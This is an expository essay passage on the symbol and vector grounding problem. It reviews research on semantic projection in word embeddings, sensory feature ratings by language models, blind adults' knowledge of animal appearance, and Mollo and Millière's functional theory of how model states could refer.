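A model could represent every negation and quantity in a text and still have no connection to anything outside the text. Text records much about the perceived world, such as how big horses are and what colour flamingos are, and experiments can measure how much of this a model learns. Determining whether the model's numbers refer to horses and flamingos requires a theory of reference as well as experiments.

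### Placing animals on a line from small to large

Cosine similarity gives two words one overall score, but people can compare things in many respects. They find dolphins and alligators alike in size but very different in how dangerous they are. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) tested whether static embeddings contain such separate comparisons, using 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings trained on about 42 billion words of web text.

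Semantic projection is the technique, mentioned earlier, of placing words on a line between two opposites. For size, subtracting the average embedding of "small", "little" and "tiny" from that of "large", "big" and "huge" gives a direction d, and the position of an animal with embedding x is

(x · d) / |d|

The subtraction matters because "large" and "small" have much in common. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the first recording size and the second recording whatever the two size words share. "Large" is (1, 3), "small" is (−1, 3), "horse" is (2, 1) and "mouse" is (−1, 6). "Mouse" then has a higher cosine with "large" (0.88) than "horse" does (0.71). Subtracting "small" from "large" cancels the shared part and gives d = (2, 0). Along d, "horse" is at 2 and "mouse" is at −1.

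Grand and colleagues tried this on 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by danger and first names by gender. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the average ratings and the projected positions was 0.47. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender. For pairs of items from the same category, the projection typically matched people's ordering 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

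The results were much worse without the subtraction. Projecting onto only the words at the high end of a scale, such as "large", gave a median correlation of 0.18, and using only the low end gave 0. Cosines with the words at either end did worse still. The embeddings therefore contain orderings that the cosine between "horse" and "large" does not show.

The method failed on cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by location (−0.12), and it recovered intelligence for some categories but not others. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this, since it was only weakly related to how well the projection did. Grand and colleagues leave the causes open. They also report a median correlation of 0.61 after adjusting for noise in the ratings. This figure is too high, because they divided by the agreement between one rater and the rest, and an average of 25 people's ratings is much less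 noisy than one person's.

The sizes given by projection also matched people's ratings well for mythological creatures. The text and the ratings both reflect what people believe, and projection can recover those beliefs whether or not they match anything in the world.

### Features that move together

In the 1950s, psychologists found that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales, such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, mostly reduce to three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tests for the same pattern in the input embedding tables of language models. The researchers built 28 directions, each from ten pairs of opposites. They then computed the cosine between each direction and the embeddings of 301 words, and compared these scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750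 people in the United States.

In three Gemma 3 models, the correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Three combined scales accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the scores. If the 28 original scales were unrelated, three combined scales would account for about 11 per cent. The strongest combined scale again ran from bad to good. The next ran from "plain" to "spicy", which is closer to vividness than to strength. The two larger Gemma models also accept images, but Kozlowski and colleagues found similar, somewhat weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

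The directions themselves are not at right angles. Two directions tended to have a high cosine when people's ratings on the two scales went together, with a correlation of 0.76. This makes it hard to adjust one feature alone. If f and g are two directions of length 1, moving a word w a distance c along f changes its position on g as well:

(w + cf) · g = w · g + c × cos(f, g)

With a cosine of 0.3, every step towards "beautiful" is also three-tenths of a step towards "kind".

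Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether this affects what a model writes. They shifted a word's embedding along one direction by 35 per cent of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects were larger when the two directions had a higher cosine similarity, averaging about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

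An engineer can avoid the geometric side effect by moving along f − cos(f, g) × g, which leaves the position on g unchanged. But that direction represents beauty without its usual association with kindness, which may not be what people mean by beauty. Whitening, which removes such overlaps from the whole table, lowered average agreement with human ratings by about 20 per cent, so some of the overlap evidently reflects how people use the words.

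### Smells, touches and movements

People often write about kindness and beauty but seldom need to describe how a petal feels. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four language models. The models received instructions like those given to the human raters, so the study tests what the models write and not their embeddings directly.

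The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso or rest of the head. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's, and most correlations for the general features were above 0.5. The correlations for the senses and actions were significantly lower.

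Because people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Features | GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text | GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
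| Senses | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Actions | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All six successes on senses and actions were GPT-4's. To test whether training on images was the reason, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with vision in the human ratings. Ease of imagining correlates strongly (0.69) and taste hardly at all (0.01). GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most correlated with vision, and the strength of that correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent.

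One would expect this pattern if images helped, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and the companies have published few details of their training. Xu and colleagues call this analysis a pilot. A cleaner test would train the same network twice, once with images and once without.

The questions about the senses also concern experience that a model does not have. To answer "How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?", a model has to guess how people would answer, including how they use the scale. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes earlier work on a different kind of rating, the age at which people learn a word, and reports that further training on 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates. A model may therefore answer a prompt poorly even when it has the information.

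*The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts. It found a large and consistent difference between the models and people for these concepts too. Yet a search inside two Gemma 3 models found features related to bodily and social experience.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

People who have never seen an animal can learn what it looks like partly from language. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared how 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. How often each group put two animals in the same pile correlated between the groups at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour.

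Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a flamingo is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. If blind people learned appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should do best on whatever sighted people describe most easily. Colour was by far the easiest to describe, since sighted people agreed closely on words such as "pink" and "grey", but blind and sighted people differed most on colour.

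Blind people's knowledge of animals is also less fine-grained than sighted people's. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did.

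In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) replied that word embeddings contain some of the same information without a mechanism for inference. Cosine distances between the animals' names correlated significantly with both groups' sorting, though much less for colour than for shape. Comparing an animal's name with words such as "feathers" and "fur" also identified its type of skin more often than chance.

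Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the embeddings on every feature. The embeddings also led to mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is evidence against cosine similarity as a model of how blind people reason, but weaker evidence against the embeddings themselves. Lewis and colleagues used the same distances between animals to predict how people sorted them by shape, by texture and by colour, so those distances could not have matched three different sortings. Semantic projection, or a probe for each feature, would be a fairer test of what the embeddings contain.

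Later work supports the emphasis on inference. In *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen describes a study in which blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but the two groups shared an understanding of why things have the colours they do.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair. Individual blind people's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The average estimates of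 both blind and sighted people closely followed separate ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object. A blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours attract their attention.

GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of individuals in either group. For differences within pairs, its estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). It explained its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues say their version of GPT-4 was trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues class GPT-4 as trained on images too. If Xu and colleagues are right, this result does not show what a machine can learn from text alone.

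The evidence from blind people shows that language can convey much about appearance, including colour, which has no counterpart in touch or hearing. It does not show that language could do this for a learner with no senses. Blind people have handled bananas, heard birds and talked with others about things they could both reach. Harnad could argue that they already have a grounded vocabulary and extend it by description.

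### Matching words to pictures by structure alone

The relabelling argument was that one pattern of cosines could fit many different sets of things. A way to test it is to hide the labels. A program receives the similarities among a set of words, from a model trained only on text, and the similarities among pictures of the same things, from a model trained only on pictures. It then looks for the pairing of words with pictures that makes the two tables agree best. If w(i, j) is the similarity of two words and v that of the pictures paired with them, the program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

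Σ [w(i, j) − v(picture of i, picture of j)]²

Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for "apple" and "pear", 0.3 for "apple" and "lorry", and 0.2 for "pear" and "lorry". Pictures A, B and C show an apple, a pear and a lorry, and their cosines are 0.7 for A and B, 0.35 for A and C, and 0.25 for B and C. With the correct pairing of words and pictures, the squared differences between the word cosines and the picture cosines add up to 0.015. Swapping the apple and the pear gives 0.035, and any pairing that misplaces the lorry gives at least 0.365. The cosines therefore clearly identify the lorry, but the fruit would be swapped if errors lowered the cosine for A and C and raised the one for B and C by just over 0.05 each.

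More words provide more clues but also more pairings to rule out. Thirty animals can be paired with thirty pictures in more than 10³² ways. Even if two tables correlate moderately when their labels are already matched, as in the studies of blind people, an incorrect pairing might produce a correlation at least as high.

The program must also get no help from people. CLIP fails this condition because it is trained on pictures paired with captions. The alignments between word embeddings and images that Søgaard cites would test uniqueness only if the program started without matched examples. If researchers supply some pairs and the program extends them to new words, the two spaces must have a similar shape, but the supplied pairs have already ruled out many other ways to match them. Translation between separately trained text spaces without a dictionary shows that matching by structure can work,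 although both spaces are built from language.

A unique match between word and picture embeddings would considerably weaken the relabelling argument. But it would only connect the embedding of "apple" to the embedding of a picture, and we would still need to explain what makes the picture's embedding about apples.

### How internal states could refer

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière make the same point about the senses in general. Harnad's solution connects the word "football" to stored sights and sounds of footballs, but these are also representations, so the connection does not explain how any of them refers to a football. Linking the word to other words or to database entries does not explain this either. Mollo and Millière therefore focus on reference.

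Under one proposal, taken from theories that explain content by function, an internal state must meet two conditions to be linked to something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Tree rings meet only the first condition, because they vary with rainfall but trees did not evolve them to record it.

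The training history also explains how a state can misrepresent something. If training kept a state because it signals dogs, and a fox activates it, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog. A theory based on correlation alone would have trouble explaining why the state is about dogs only, rather than dogs and some foxes.

Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the condition about information because the people who write text live in the world and describe it. This is their answer to the octopus argument. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books, instruments and other people, but a model trained only on text depends on indirect links for everything.

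To meet the condition about history, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. They argue that because accuracy depends on how the world is, a state that this training preserves for helping to produce true answers has the function of carrying information about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text could sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game needs to keep track of the pieces, and researchers have found internal states in such models that encode the position and affect the predicted moves.

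On this account, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for linking words to things. A model that takes in pictures may represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if a separate system controls the robot's movements. In a later summary of their argument, Mollo and Millière single out robots trained on seeing, language and acting together, because that training can favour internal states that help the robot change the world in a particular way. They do not claim that any of these systems understands language or is conscious.

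Fine-tuning may support their conclusion less firmly than they suggest. When people rate a chatbot's answers, training favours what the raters approve of, including common misconceptions, so a state could survive because it carries information about people's opinions. Where raters check answers against reliable evidence, or a program runs the model's code, success depends more directly on the facts. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, objects that people also select a simple industrial controller's internal states for guiding successful behaviour. A defender could accept that such a controller minimally represents temperature, but anyone who thinks meaning requires more will find the conditions too weak. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant notion but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

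### Which evidence bears on reference

If Mollo and Millière are right, projections, ratings and matched structures are evidence about whether a model carries information about the world, but they do not show why training kept that information. GloVe orders the mythological creatures by size even though their names refer to nothing, so a model can carry information associated with a word that has no referent.

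Evidence about history has to come from training and from experiments on the model's internal states. Researchers could look for a state that tracks some fact, change it, and see whether the model's answers about that fact change as expected. Kozlowski and colleagues showed that shifting the embedding of "winter" can change answers in this way, but the answers concerned kindness and beauty, which are associations with winter rather than facts about it. Researchers could also compare the model before and after fine-tuning to see whether rewarding true answers strengthened the state. Cases where the truth differs from what most people write or approve of would be especially informative, because they would help show whether the state tracks the world or people's opinions.

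The case that word2vec's vectors refer to things is weaker than the case for a fine-tuned chatbot. Word2vec's training keeps whatever helps predict neighbouring words, so the most obvious function of its vectors is to carry information about those words. People can write almost anything about dogs, so the words near "dog" depend less strictly on what dogs are like than legal moves in a board game depend on the position. Still, they depend on it partly, which could support the view that the vectors refer to things.

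Other theories require different evidence. Piantadosi and Hill would examine a model's internal relations, while Hattangadi and Schoubye would first want evidence that the model has intentions.

Measuring cosines cannot settle whether Mollo and Millière's conditions hold. If a random number generator happened to produce the same table of embeddings as a trained model, every cosine and projection would be the same. But the random table would have no causal connection to dogs and no history of selection, so on their theory its entry for "dog" would not refer to anything.
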